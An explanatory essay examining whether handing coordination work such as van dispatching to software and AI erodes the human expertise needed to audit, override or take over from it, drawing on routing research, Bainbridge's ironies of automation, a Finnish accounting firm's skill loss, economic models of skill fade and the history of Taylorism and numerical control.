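# Does delegating coordination to AI erode the human expertise needed to oversee it?

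## What do human coordinators know that an overseer of AI would need?

Coordination means deciding who does what and when, and adjusting when plans fail. Dispatchers, shift supervisors and middle managers all do it. Since the early 2010s companies have handed parts of this work to software, first in ride-hailing and food delivery, later in warehouses, shops and offices. People usually stay on in some role, partly as overseers who check the software's decisions and correct them where needed. The worry is that overseers need the know-how of the old coordinators, and that people lose it, or never acquire it, once software does the coordinating.

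### A closed bridge

Suppose a parcel company runs twelve vans from one depot. At 9:40 the police close a bridge, and four of the vans still have stops on the far side. The routing software has every van's position, remaining addresses, promised delivery times and free space. It produces new routes within seconds, and they are probably better on distance and driving time than any a person could draw up.

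The dispatcher reads the software's new plan and changes it. The plan gives a pharmacy to the nearest van, but she gives it to a driver ten minutes farther away, because the pharmacist and the nearest driver fell out in the spring and the pharmacist now opens and checks every box that driver brings. The plan also makes deliveries to a garden center and a garage forty minutes late. The garden center can wait, but the garage has a car on the lift and a mechanic with nothing to do until the part arrives. The same van also has to collect a return from the garage before the afternoon trailer leaves, so a delay there would delay the depot too. She moves the garage up. Two drivers have phoned about the closed bridge, one saying it will reopen within the hour and the other that it will stay shut all day. She plans for all day, because the second driver is usually right about such things and the first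 tends to tell people what they want to hear.

The depot's database has no field for which driver copes with which customer, or which delays spread, or whose word to trust.

Researchers who write routing software keep finding corrections like hers. Canoy and Guns (2019), in *Vehicle routing by learning from historical solutions*, worked with a small transport company and observed that route planners heavily modify the software's routes, or ignore them and reuse an old plan that worked. Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, similarly report that planners in Canadian log trucking follow unwritten rules about places, times and vehicles, and rarely carry out the software's optimal plan unchanged.

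Bill Tracey drove for 22 years before becoming a dispatcher, and in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking he called planning around customers' needs "the toughest thing to adjust to when I came inside". His is only one account, but it suggests that driving experience alone does not teach everything a dispatcher needs to know.

### Why the knowledge stays unwritten

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully write down, and they learn it mostly by doing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he pointed out that people can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how.

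In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. He thought no central planner could collect this knowledge because it is scattered among individuals and goes out of date quickly. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty space on half-loaded tramp steamers.

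Coordinators rely on both sorts of knowledge. The dispatcher could explain the pharmacist's quarrel in one sentence if asked, but she would have much more trouble writing down how she decides which driver to believe. The term coordination knowledge covers everything a coordinator knows about people, dependencies, exceptions and workarounds, much of it tacit.

A company could easily record some of this knowledge, such as the quarrel. *Learn-n-Route* (2021), a later paper on the same routing problem, gives one reason companies often don't: planners may find it easier to alter an old plan by hand than to keep the system's information up to date. Other knowledge is hard to record even when somebody tries. Canoy and Guns cite earlier work on vehicle dispatching, in which collecting examples of past decisions proved easier than extracting explicit rules from the people who made them.

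Groups hold this knowledge as well as individuals do, and there are two established ideas about how. One is transactive memory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced in the 1980s. Members of a group remember more together than any of them could alone, because each keeps track of who knows what. The dispatcher doesn't know whether a tall van fits under the railway arch on the detour, but she knows which driver will know. If she leaves, the driver still knows, but her replacement doesn't know whom to ask.

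The term "articulation work" comes from the sociologist Anselm Strauss, who studied hospitals. It means fitting separate tasks together so that the whole job gets done, and people tend to notice it only when nobody does it. At the depot, it includes the dispatcher ringing the garage before the garage rings her, and asking the loading crew to hold the trailer for ten minutes. No job description lists these calls, so an organization that automates a dispatcher's listed tasks may automate only part of what she did.

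### What software can recover from old plans

If planners cannot state their rules, software may still be able to infer them from what the planners did. Canoy and Guns tried this with simple counting. Let $f_{ij}$ be the number of times that past plans sent a van from stop $i$ directly to stop $j$. The estimated probability of that move is

$$t_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}+\alpha}{N_i+\alpha d}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of recorded departures from stop $i$, $d$ is the number of stops, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps unseen moves from getting a probability of zero. An ordinary routing program then takes $-\log t_{ij}$ in place of the distance between two stops, and the cheapest plan is the one most like the plans of the past. On the company's own data this produced routes closer to the planners' actual routes than distance-based planning did, and nobody had to write down a single preference.

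For a new customer, every count is zero, so the method treats every next stop as equally likely. Canoy and Guns fill this gap by mixing in ordinary distances.

Abdellaoui and colleagues went further by training three kinds of predictor on pairs of plans, each matching the plan the software proposed with the one the company carried out. Their program minimizes transport cost plus $\lambda$ times the total departure from the learned habits. With $\lambda=0$ it works like the original software, and a larger $\lambda$ moves the plan closer to what planners usually do. Combining all three predictors satisfied the unwritten rules at the smallest extra cost and reduced the daily work of manual adjustment.

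This is evidence that part of a coordinator's knowledge can survive without the coordinator, but it also reflects planners' habits. Abdellaoui and colleagues define an assignment as feasible if it appears in plans the company carried out, so the data don't distinguish a planner's insights from mistakes. They warn that planners make hand corrections locally and under time pressure, and that the quality varies from planner to planner. Some of what looks like know-how may therefore be habit or error.

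They also set aside road closures, equipment failures and swings in demand as random events for other methods to handle. The closed bridge is one of these events. A program could plan around the bridge while still following the learned habits, and it might well keep the quarrelsome driver away from the pharmacy. But nothing in the old routes would help it decide which driver to believe about the bridge.

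### Algorithmic management, from assistance to full automation

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work that human managers used to direct. Lee and colleagues coined the term in 2015 for the way ride-hailing companies manage their drivers. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin's *Algorithms at Work* (2020) divides it into three functions taken from an older theory of how employers control work. Direction specifies what workers should do, in what order, by when and how accurately. Evaluation reviews their work to correct mistakes and identify poor performers, and discipline rewards and punishes workers.

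Kellogg and colleagues name two mechanisms for each function. Software directs workers by restricting their options and recommending actions, evaluates them by recording and rating what they do, and disciplines them by replacing some and rewarding others. Direction is closest to coordination, and it is the only function the depot's routing software performs. A system that also scored drivers on speed and gave the best shifts to the fastest would perform all three. Kellogg and colleagues also list "algorithmic articulators" among the new occupations around such systems, which hints that the work of fitting tasks together can move to new people as well as disappear.

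How much the software decides alone is a separate matter. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021) rates this on a scale adapted from one that engineers devised for self-driving cars. The table adds depot examples to Wood's scale.

| Level | The human manager's part | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Reviews, ignores or overrules the system continuously, using their own judgment | The software proposes routes and the dispatcher decides on each one |
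| Partial automation | Steps in only by choice | Routes go straight to the vans unless she stops them |
| Conditional algorithmic management | Responds when the system asks, and can overrule it | The software assigns routes, scores drivers and penalizes slow ones, and calls her when a van is stuck |
| High algorithmic management | Does not need to step in | The software handles the closed bridge with nobody watching |
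| Full algorithmic management | Cannot step in | Nobody has any means of changing a route |

From the conditional level upward, one system directs, evaluates and disciplines at once. Wood considers full automation a long way off and perhaps never practical. A later review with the same title, *Algorithmic Management*, places most known systems at the conditional level and treats ride-hailing as a rare example of the high level. Wood notes that even food-delivery platforms have kept human dispatchers who watch riders and orders in real time and sort out problems. For most organizations, then, the practical issue is what a person needs to know to respond when the system alerts them.

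### Audit, override and takeover

"Oversight" covers three jobs with rather different requirements. The requirements below come from reasoning about the jobs, not from measurement.

An audit checks after the fact whether a system's decisions were sound, so the auditor has time to pull records, talk to drivers and compare outcomes. A statistician with no dispatching experience could find some faults, such as one driver getting the worst route every Friday. Other faults look like normal variation to anyone who does not know why the pharmacy stop took half an hour. In *Algorithmic management in a work context*, Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues describe "algorithmic competencies", which include data analysis, critical thinking and the ability to audit and alter algorithms. Someone who has never dispatched a van could have all of these. But an auditor also needs some idea of what a good decision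 would have looked like, and coordination knowledge is one source of that idea, though perhaps not the only one.

Overriding the system means replacing one of its decisions with a human one, and there is little time to do it. The overseer has to notice the bad decision among hundreds of good ones before it takes effect, and have a better one ready. This requires local and current knowledge. A former dispatcher who left the depot before the spring would know the trade thoroughly but would still send the wrong driver to the pharmacy. The overseer also has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

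Takeover means running the coordination by hand when the system fails or someone switches it off. It plausibly demands the most of an overseer, who must plan all the routes at once and quickly, know whom to ask about what, and have enough recent practice to keep up. Someone who can spot the one bad route out of twelve may not be able to build all twelve. Takeover also needs enough people. Wood quotes Lee and colleagues' finding that ride-hailing software lets a few managers in each city oversee hundreds of drivers, and a few managers could not dispatch that many drivers by hand, however much they knew.

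### How much coordination organizations have delegated

In February 2025 the OECD published an employer survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Its working paper, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), defines algorithmic management as software that fully or partly automates tasks traditionally done by human managers. The OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of the mid-level managers who responded in the United States said their firm had at least one such tool. The average for the four European countries was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%.

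Much of that is due to the definition. The OECD counted fifteen uses, and a firm qualified if it had any one of them, including software that only records working hours. The closest match to coordination is tools that instruct workers by allocating schedules or tasks, assigning clients or giving task instructions. The figures for these tools were 90% in the United States, 69% in the European countries and 25% in Japan.

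About 60% of managers who used the tools said the quality of their decisions had improved, which they credited to more information, speed and autonomy. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, including unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%) and an inability to follow the system's logic (27%), which would also make the system harder to audit. These figures reflect managers' perceptions and don't show whether they could still draw up the schedule without the tool.

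Surveys of workers give much lower numbers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) interviewed 4,000 people in Spain and 3,000 in Germany face to face between September 2021 and March 2022. The JRC's *The rise of digital monitoring and algorithmic management of work* (2023) reports that almost 20% of Spanish workers and just over 10% of German workers got their shifts or working hours automatically from a digital device. The shares who got their tasks this way were 16% and 7%. The 7% is compatible with the OECD's 78% of German firms because the OECD survey asked whether a firm had any tool at all, while the JRC survey asked whether a machine gave the individual worker their tasks, which is much closer to delegated coordination.

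The practice is common across the European Union. A follow-up survey in 2024 and 2025 covered every member state. The JRC's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 24% of workers had automatically allocated schedules and 21% had automatically allocated tasks. Algorithmic direction was most common in transport, the dispatcher's industry.

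Machines and AI are taking on managers' tasks in office work too. In 2025 Haaga-Helia, a Finnish university of applied sciences, surveyed more than 1,700 knowledge workers, and nearly half had encountered a machine or AI doing a manager's task, such as tracking progress toward goals, proposing next steps or giving feedback. The researchers repeated the survey with managers in spring 2026 and analysed 323 responses. Of these managers, 57% thought AI was better than people at analysing deviations and 43% thought it was better at optimizing operations, but only 3% thought it could build trust better.

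Haaga-Helia also asked whether the managers would change their own assessment on an AI's recommendation. Their average level of trust was 50% for dividing up responsibilities in a project, a coordination task, and 33% for choosing a new employee. What managers say they would do may differ from what they do. Still, more than half of them rated AI above people at spotting departures from the plan, which is much of an overseer's job. The payments company Block plans to go further and replace layers of management with AI.

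### Four links

None of these surveys shows that anyone has lost knowledge they needed. Inferring such a loss from widespread delegation requires a chain of four claims.

1. **The knowledge exists.** Coordinators know things about their work that the records do not hold. Planners' hand corrections support this, with the reservation that some corrections are only habit.
2. **Delegation removes it.** People who stop coordinating lose the knowledge, or newcomers never gain it. Jarrahi and colleagues argue that handing decisions to algorithms may deprive managers of the trial and error from which tacit knowledge comes. They cite a study of recruiters with AI search tools, who sometimes missed the chance to develop strategies of their own.
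3. **Oversight needs it.** An overseer without the knowledge does a worse job of audit, override or takeover. This fails if understanding the algorithm turns out to matter more than understanding the work.
4. **Nothing else can replace it.** Better records, rules learned from past plans, deliberate training and the knowledge of front-line workers all fall short. The routing experiments already put some pressure on this claim, at least for decisions that recur.

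Delegating coordination to AI erodes the expertise needed for oversight only if every step in that argument holds. All the steps may hold when oversight means taking over from the AI, but not when it means auditing the AI's work.

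## How could handing over coordination wear that knowledge away?

The argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it is more than forty years old. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about the operators of automated process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Researchers still cite the paper when they ask who will step in if an AI system fails.

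### What the operator keeps

Bainbridge began by observing that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining work is usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Nobody designed this as a job, so the operator may get little support in doing it.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again. Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves suffers too, because people quickly recall what they use often. They build this knowledge by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Operators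 also have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

The operator also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been waiting for alarms doesn't have that feel, and in an emergency may have to act before they can get it.

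Even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also have to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge thought a person could at most judge whether those decisions looked acceptable.

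She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day, supervised by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. If that is right, ten good years of human supervision are weak evidence that the next ten will go well, because the supervisors learned the trade under conditions that no longer exist.

Her final irony is that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training. Operators who handle alarms all day get plenty of practice through normal work, but they get none when the system almost never needs intervention. The same should hold for routing software. The planners in Canoy and Guns's study rewrote the software's routes or ignored them, so they were still planning every day. They would lose that practice only if the software became good enough for them to use its routes unchanged.

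Bainbridge drew on other people's studies of plants and cockpits and did not measure loss of skill herself. She mentions scheduling only in passing, as one of the skills operators need to practise. Dispatching also differs from running a plant, where the physics stays the same from year to year. Drivers leave, customers move and quarrels end, so even a dispatcher with a perfect memory would fall behind if the drivers stopped phoning her.

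### Four routes

Forgetting is therefore only one of at least four ways an organization can lose coordination knowledge, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Skill fade, which Bainbridge described, happens when someone stops using a skill and gets worse at it. The dispatcher stays at the depot, approves the software's routes for three years, and finds that she can no longer build twelve of her own before the vans leave. In the economic model of *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a more reliable AI reduces both how often a firm needs human skill and how often its workers use it. One of the model's assumptions is that workers who are already at least as good as the AI keep their skill however little they use it, which rules out the decline in experts that Bainbridge expected.

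Non-acquisition means newcomers never learn the skill because software now does the work that taught it. People in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that these tasks are likely to be the first that organizations hand to AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who never learned the basics lack the knowledge to intervene when an agent fails.

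Cutting trainee posts is the most obvious way to stop novices from acquiring expertise. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how knowledge could pass on badly even without such cuts. In the model, every novice works with one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. When machines take over more routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer need go to weaker experts, so they learn less and later have less to teach. The best practices then spread more slowly, even if as many novices have jobs as before. The effect reverses if automation saves the best experts so much supervising time that they take on more novices in total. Ide acknowledges that direct evidence of this reshuffling is scarce. If it does happen, a firm's number of trainees would not show whether it was passing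 on its knowledge.

When people leave, the organization loses their knowledge at once, however fresh it is. The dispatcher retires, or the company cuts her post, but the software still produces routes the next morning, so nothing seems to be missing. Rohde (2026) calls this capability masking in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*. Rohde argues that managers see plausible output, infer that they have replaced the ability behind it, and hire fewer people. Apprenticeships and tacit knowledge then dwindle. Rohde presents no new data and argues mainly from software development, so this is a hypothesis for other kinds of work.

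Coordinators can lose touch with the people they coordinate even if nobody leaves and nothing is forgotten. The dispatcher heard about the pharmacist's quarrel because drivers ring her about their routes and complain about other things on the same call. Once a tablet in the van gives them the routes, they have less reason to ring. She may still plan as well as before, but with knowledge of the depot that is six months out of date.

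### The accounting firm

All four appeared in one office in Finland. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gave the first account of the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller one after further interviews in 2020. The staff names are pseudonyms.

The firm had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units kept the books for other companies. Part of that work was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and vehicles. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over the years it is used, which is called depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. If nobody tracks the difference, it grows from year to year and becomes very hard to trace. The regulations give little practical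 guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

In 2008 the firm adopted specialized software for this. Accountants entered an asset's cost and the depreciation method to use. The software calculated the figures for both purposes, allocated the differences between them, and filled in forms that matched the tax office's own. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed, and a help function showed how it had reached a result. To keep some expertise in-house, the firm appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others what it had covered.

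By all accounts in the interviews, the software worked, and the accountants liked it. In 2015, management decided to put the whole firm on one standard accounting system and withdrew the specialized software along with the old main system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel.

They had tried to tell management beforehand what the new system should include. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 that they couldn't be specific, because they no longer knew everything the old software did. One accountant recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences. The key user, who disliked the decision to withdraw the software, left soon afterwards.

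Some months later the tax agency and the firm's clients began to ask why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't known they needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's makers, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

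One accountant, Sue, had fifteen years at the firm and long experience of fixed assets, but her skill had faded. Another, Amy, had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned to do the harder cases by hand. The firm then lost most of its remaining expertise when the key user left. The accountants had also talked to the tax authorities routinely, but those exchanges almost stopped once the software's reports gave the authorities nothing to query.

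### Relearning the work

The firm did recover. The accountants studied the law and the old software's manual. They could still open old client records in an offline version of the software, so they used its figures to work out its method. They asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the tax rules. Managers held workshops on example cases and sent staff to courses at the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so that the next person would not have to start from nothing. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

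The team also changed how it worked. Carol, the head of the unit, wanted the know-how to come from within the team, with the team leader helping only when nobody else could. The accounting manager was deeply frustrated at losing the software but thought staff would now be better able to notice a wrong number.

This recovery depended partly on things a coordinator might not have. The tax rules were in print, the old records were available for comparison, and the software's makers were willing to sell their help. Errors in a balance sheet can also wait for months, while a depot whose routing software stops working has perhaps ten minutes.

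### How the loss fed itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew a diagram of feedback loops to explain why the skills disappeared. It starts from a burdensome task, which people can lighten by doing it attentively until they become good at it or by handing it to software. Both work, but learning takes years and the software helps at once. The researchers compare the software to drinking coffee when tired, which helps quickly but doesn't fix the lack of sleep.

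They call the attentive way of working "mindful conduction" and divide it into three kinds.

- **Activity awareness** means following the steps of the task, whether one carries them out or watches the software do so. The accountants stopped thinking about what went on behind the screen, and they rarely opened the help function that would have shown them.
- **Competence maintenance** means keeping up with the field, here mainly tax law. Amy recalled tuning out during training sessions, since the software would take care of any change in the rules.
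- **Output assessment** means checking the result before it goes out. The accountants sent the software's reports to the tax agency without examining them, though they were legally responsible for them. When the agency asked a question, one of them pasted in the answer that the software suggested.

Two vicious circles link these habits to the loss of skill. In the first, relying on software that never seems to fail makes workers complacent, so they pay less attention and their skill declines. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software. In the second, reliance frees up time, the firm gets more done with the same staff, and managers see no reason to insist on training. At this firm, only the key user had to attend outside courses, and nobody assessed the other accountants' skills.

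The loss stayed hidden because the software was so good. An accountant who is losing her skill normally makes errors, and the tax office calls about them. Here the software kept the reports correct regardless of what the accountants understood, so the calls stopped and the accountants seemed competent. The help function and the key user may also have reassured people, since they suggested that anyone who needed an explanation could get one. The measure managers could see was output, which had gone up.

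Carol could do fixed-asset accounting herself, yet even she discovered the problem only after the switch, when she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and learned that they came from the software's report. Asking that question in any of the previous years would have revealed the problem with almost no effort.

### How much one firm can prove

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, but only four of them had experienced the loss of skill themselves. These four described it from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the years with the software. It is also unclear how long the software was used, since the figure is seven years in the 2023 paper and over a decade in the 2018 paper.

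The researchers were studying automation and accountants' working lives in general when they came across the problem. That makes the interviews more believable, because nobody had invited them in to hear a complaint about lost skills. But it also means there is no count of firms that switched off similar software and managed well. The 2018 paper proposed comparing firms that kept such software with firms that dropped it, which would be a much better test.

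The loops were built to explain this one case. Four practitioners at two other accounting companies found the diagram convincing, which suggests that it describes something people in the trade recognize, but they did not test whether each cause has the effect shown. Some of the trouble may also have had little to do with skill, because the new system lacked a function that the work required and the accountants suddenly had far more to do by hand. Fully practised accountants might have struggled with that too, though they would presumably have known that the differences needed allocating.

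Finally, fixed-asset accounting differs from coordination in that it has correct answers, which a consultant can reconstruct years later. The case is good evidence that people can lose the ability to take over a complicated task without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence that they can lose the knowledge of which driver to believe. Even so, it has become a standard reference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, cites it as one of two studies showing that reliance on AI and automation erodes expertise.

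### Risks that a language model imagined

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) sorted 8,356 scenarios of what might go wrong with AI agents at work into 15 categories. The largest was mistakes by the agents, at 30.6%, followed by "capability erosion", the loss of workers' own abilities, at 21.3%. Most of the capability erosion scenarios concerned decision-making and oversight (17.0% of all scenarios). In these, workers stop questioning, checking or independently judging what the agent produces. The percentages are shares of scenarios that might happen, so they don't measure how common the loss is.

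The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote all 8,356 scenarios, so none is an observed case. The researchers gave it 2,078 computer-based tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked it for up to five risks for each. Their prompt described their own framework of risks, which already included over-reliance on agents. They used 233 real incidents and failures to draw up the categories, but the percentages cover only the model's scenarios.

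The researchers then asked 45 workers to rate ten scenarios each from their own occupations, and the average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5. A second language model rated the whole collection 4.81 for plausibility but only 1.80 for originality. That is roughly what one would expect if gpt-4o-mini was reproducing decades of warnings in the tradition of Bainbridge from its training data. La Malfa and colleagues state that their percentages do not estimate how often these risks occur in real workplaces.

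In 97% of the researchers' capability-erosion scenarios the agent assists a worker, and in only 3% it replaces one. They conclude that assistance is not inherently safe, which may well be true. But the split is probably due largely to the definitions, because a scenario in which the agent does the whole task has no worker whose skills could fade. A company that replaced its dispatcher outright would lose her knowledge faster than one that gave her an assistant.

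### When managers see the loss coming

The accounting firm's managers were caught by surprise, but Gan and Gan (2026) argue in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that better-informed managers might also have let the skills fade. In their model, an organization uses both people and an automated checker to catch errors. It knows that human skill fades without practice and that the checker will sometimes be unavailable, and it decides how much practice to pay for.

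Let $m$ be the probability of missing an error while the checker works, $K$ the amount of human skill, and $G$ the precision of the checker. The argument depends on one condition:

$$\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial K\,\partial G}>0$$

More skill always lowers $m$, but the condition means that it lowers $m$ by less when the checker is better. Each dollar spent on practice therefore achieves less on an ordinary day, so the organization spends less on practice. Skill matters just as much as before on days when the checker fails, but if those days are rare, they may not justify the cost.

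In a worked example, Gan and Gan compare organizations whose checkers differ in how informative they are. The organization with the least informative checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The organization with the most informative checker has stopped routine practice altogether. It catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. If it starts retraining immediately, it comes within 6 percentage points of the other organization after ten periods.

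These numbers come from assumed values, and the condition doesn't hold everywhere, since some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable. Still, the model shows that the skill can be lost without complacency. In the model, the organization with the better checker also has lower costs on average, even after counting the errors it misses during failures. Letting the skill go can therefore be sensible for a firm that cares about average cost, but it is a bad choice where a single missed error could be a disaster or where other people bear the harm.

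### Forty planners

The following example shows how the routes of loss add up. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

A firm has 40 planners, all fully practised, on the day that software takes over the planning. Each year 15% of them leave. The firm fills their posts, but the replacements never plan by hand. Those who stay keep 90% of their skill from one year to the next. After $t$ years, the firm's skill equals that of

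$$40\times(0.85\times0.90)^t$$

fully practised planners. After five years about 18 of the original planners remain, each with 59% of their old skill, so together they are worth 10 or 11 fully practised ones. The firm still employs 40 people with the title of planner.

| What the firm does | Original planners after five years | Worth in fully practised planners |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 10 or 11 |
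| Cuts half the posts at the start | 9 | 5 |
| Gives the original planners regular manual practice | 18 | 18 |
| Gives newcomers manual practice as well | 18 | 29 |
| Cuts half the posts, then gives everyone practice | 9 | 14 |

With these numbers, a firm that does nothing loses the equivalent of about 29 or 30 planners. Roughly three-quarters of that loss comes from people leaving without anyone learning what they knew, and the rest comes from veterans' skills fading.

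Cutting half the posts halves the skill on the first day, a loss that would otherwise take a little over two and a half years. This assumes the firm randomly picks who leaves. It would lose more if the best planners took the severance pay and found other jobs.

The rows with practice assume that regular manual planning keeps the original planners at full skill and brings newcomers who take part to half that level on average. Practice for the original planners alone raises the total from 10 or 11 to 18. Including the 22 newcomers adds another 11. The calculation does not test whether practice works this well or account for what it would cost.

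The sums leave out the effect of losing contact with customers and drivers, so a planner who counts as fully practised here may still have an outdated picture of them. In the sums, two half-skilled planners also count as equal to one good one, which is doubtful when a bridge closes and somebody has to decide quickly. The 90% could also be far off, since measured rates of skill fade vary a great deal with the task.

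An organization that waits for trouble before retraining can also run short of skill before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate that if training takes four periods to have an effect, and a tenth of the organization's skill disappears in each period, it must start with 1.372 times the skill it needs. A firm that always needs the equivalent of ten practised planners would have to start with nearly 14. The firm in the illustration loses skill faster, at 23.5% a year including departures, so by the same reasoning it would need about 22. It drops below 22 during the third year.

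## Did earlier automation deskill the people left in charge?

The Finnish accounting firm lost a skill unintentionally, but in the late nineteenth century some factory managers set out to take skills away from their workers. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s about how far those managers and their successors succeeded. Most of that argument concerns machinists, mill operators and clerks. It is also relevant to overseers, because somebody had to stay in charge of each new system, and because planning and scheduling were among the first tasks that managers took away from workers.

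### The planning office

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued that modern management systematically takes knowledge away from workers. He relied heavily on the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor had trained as a machinist before he became a gang boss at the Midvale Steel Works, where, by his own account, the men had agreed to produce about a third of what they could. He fought them for two or three years to raise output, and spent much of his later career trying to free managers from depending on what only the workers knew.

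A machinist at a lathe had to choose the cutting tool, the speed, the depth of the cut and other variables, twelve in all by Taylor's count. Taylor experimented with them for 26 years and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on these results, even when, from experience, they would have chosen differently.

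Braverman found three principles in Taylor's system. Managers collect the workers' traditional knowledge and turn it into rules. They move all planning into an office of their own, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Then they use their monopoly of knowledge to dictate each step of the work. The system gave managers both control and cheaper labor. Taylor wrote that it would reach its full potential only when men of "smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

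Much of the work that moved to the office was coordination. Management planned each man's work at least a day ahead, and Taylor assured owners worried about the cost that people in the shop were already doing almost everything a planning department would do. Braverman observed that workers, and often their lower supervisors, then carried out production "more or less blindly".

In this account, a company that deskilled its machinists still employed people in a different room who knew how the work fitted together. The dispatcher is one of those people. When software takes over her planning, her knowledge may not pass to anyone. Braverman partly foresaw this, since he expected managers to separate office work from manual work and then divide it up by the same rule. But he still expected a small group of people to do the planning.

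Companies also collect the knowledge differently now. Taylor and his assistants had to understand lathe work to write rules for it, and they must have learned a great deal from 26 years of tests. Canoy and Guns's routing program only counts which stop followed which in old plans. A company can use it to copy a dispatcher's habits without anyone learning why she had them.

### The tape that recorded a machinist

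After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. David Noble, in *Social choice in machine design* (1979), used interviews, company records and factory visits to explain why one of them won.

General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed "record-playback" in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back produced identical parts. The shop needed less of the machinist's time, but it still needed a machinist for each new part.

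The alternative was numerical control. Working from the blueprint, a programmer describes the part mathematically, works out the path of the cutting tool, and breaks that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on tape. The machinist contributes nothing to these instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did most of the research. Few of the MIT engineers had ever machined anything, and they soon found that a machinist's skill was harder to reproduce than they had assumed.

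Record-playback almost disappeared, partly for what Noble describes as ordinary reasons. It could not make the most complicated shapes the air force wanted, it promised smaller savings, and it had far less funding than numerical control, on which the military had spent at least $62 million by 1959. But manufacturers also disliked that it left the machinist in control. One person who saw General Electric's demonstration asked for a machine "that will do what we say, not what we do". Noble emphasizes this motive because other histories leave it out, but his evidence doesn't show how much it mattered compared with the money.

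In the workshop, numerical control did not work as its promoters had promised. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so operators had to keep stepping in to get usable parts. One operator complained that "all you can do automatically on them is produce scrap". Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the machines but soon changed their minds. Some assigned their most skilled people and paid them extra, but kept the job's official grade low in the hope that the work would one day need little skill. Some managers locked the controls to stop operators from slowing the machines down, but this also stopped them from making necessary corrections.

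Noble concluded that the skill was still on the shop floor. He criticized Braverman for assuming that managers got what they intended. This is a serious objection, because Taylor's writings are much weaker evidence of his plan's results than of the plan itself. But Noble's machinists kept their skill largely because the machines were so unreliable, and each worn tool or faulty program gave them practice. Bainbridge pointed out a few years later that people get no such practice when they almost never have to intervene.

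### Lynn and Kongsberg

Noble also compared two factories that used the same types of computer-controlled machine tools in the late 1970s. They had similar numbers of employees and made similar products, including aircraft parts.

At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, operators were not allowed to edit the programs that ran their machines, and the controls were often locked. If a program failed on the second or third shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

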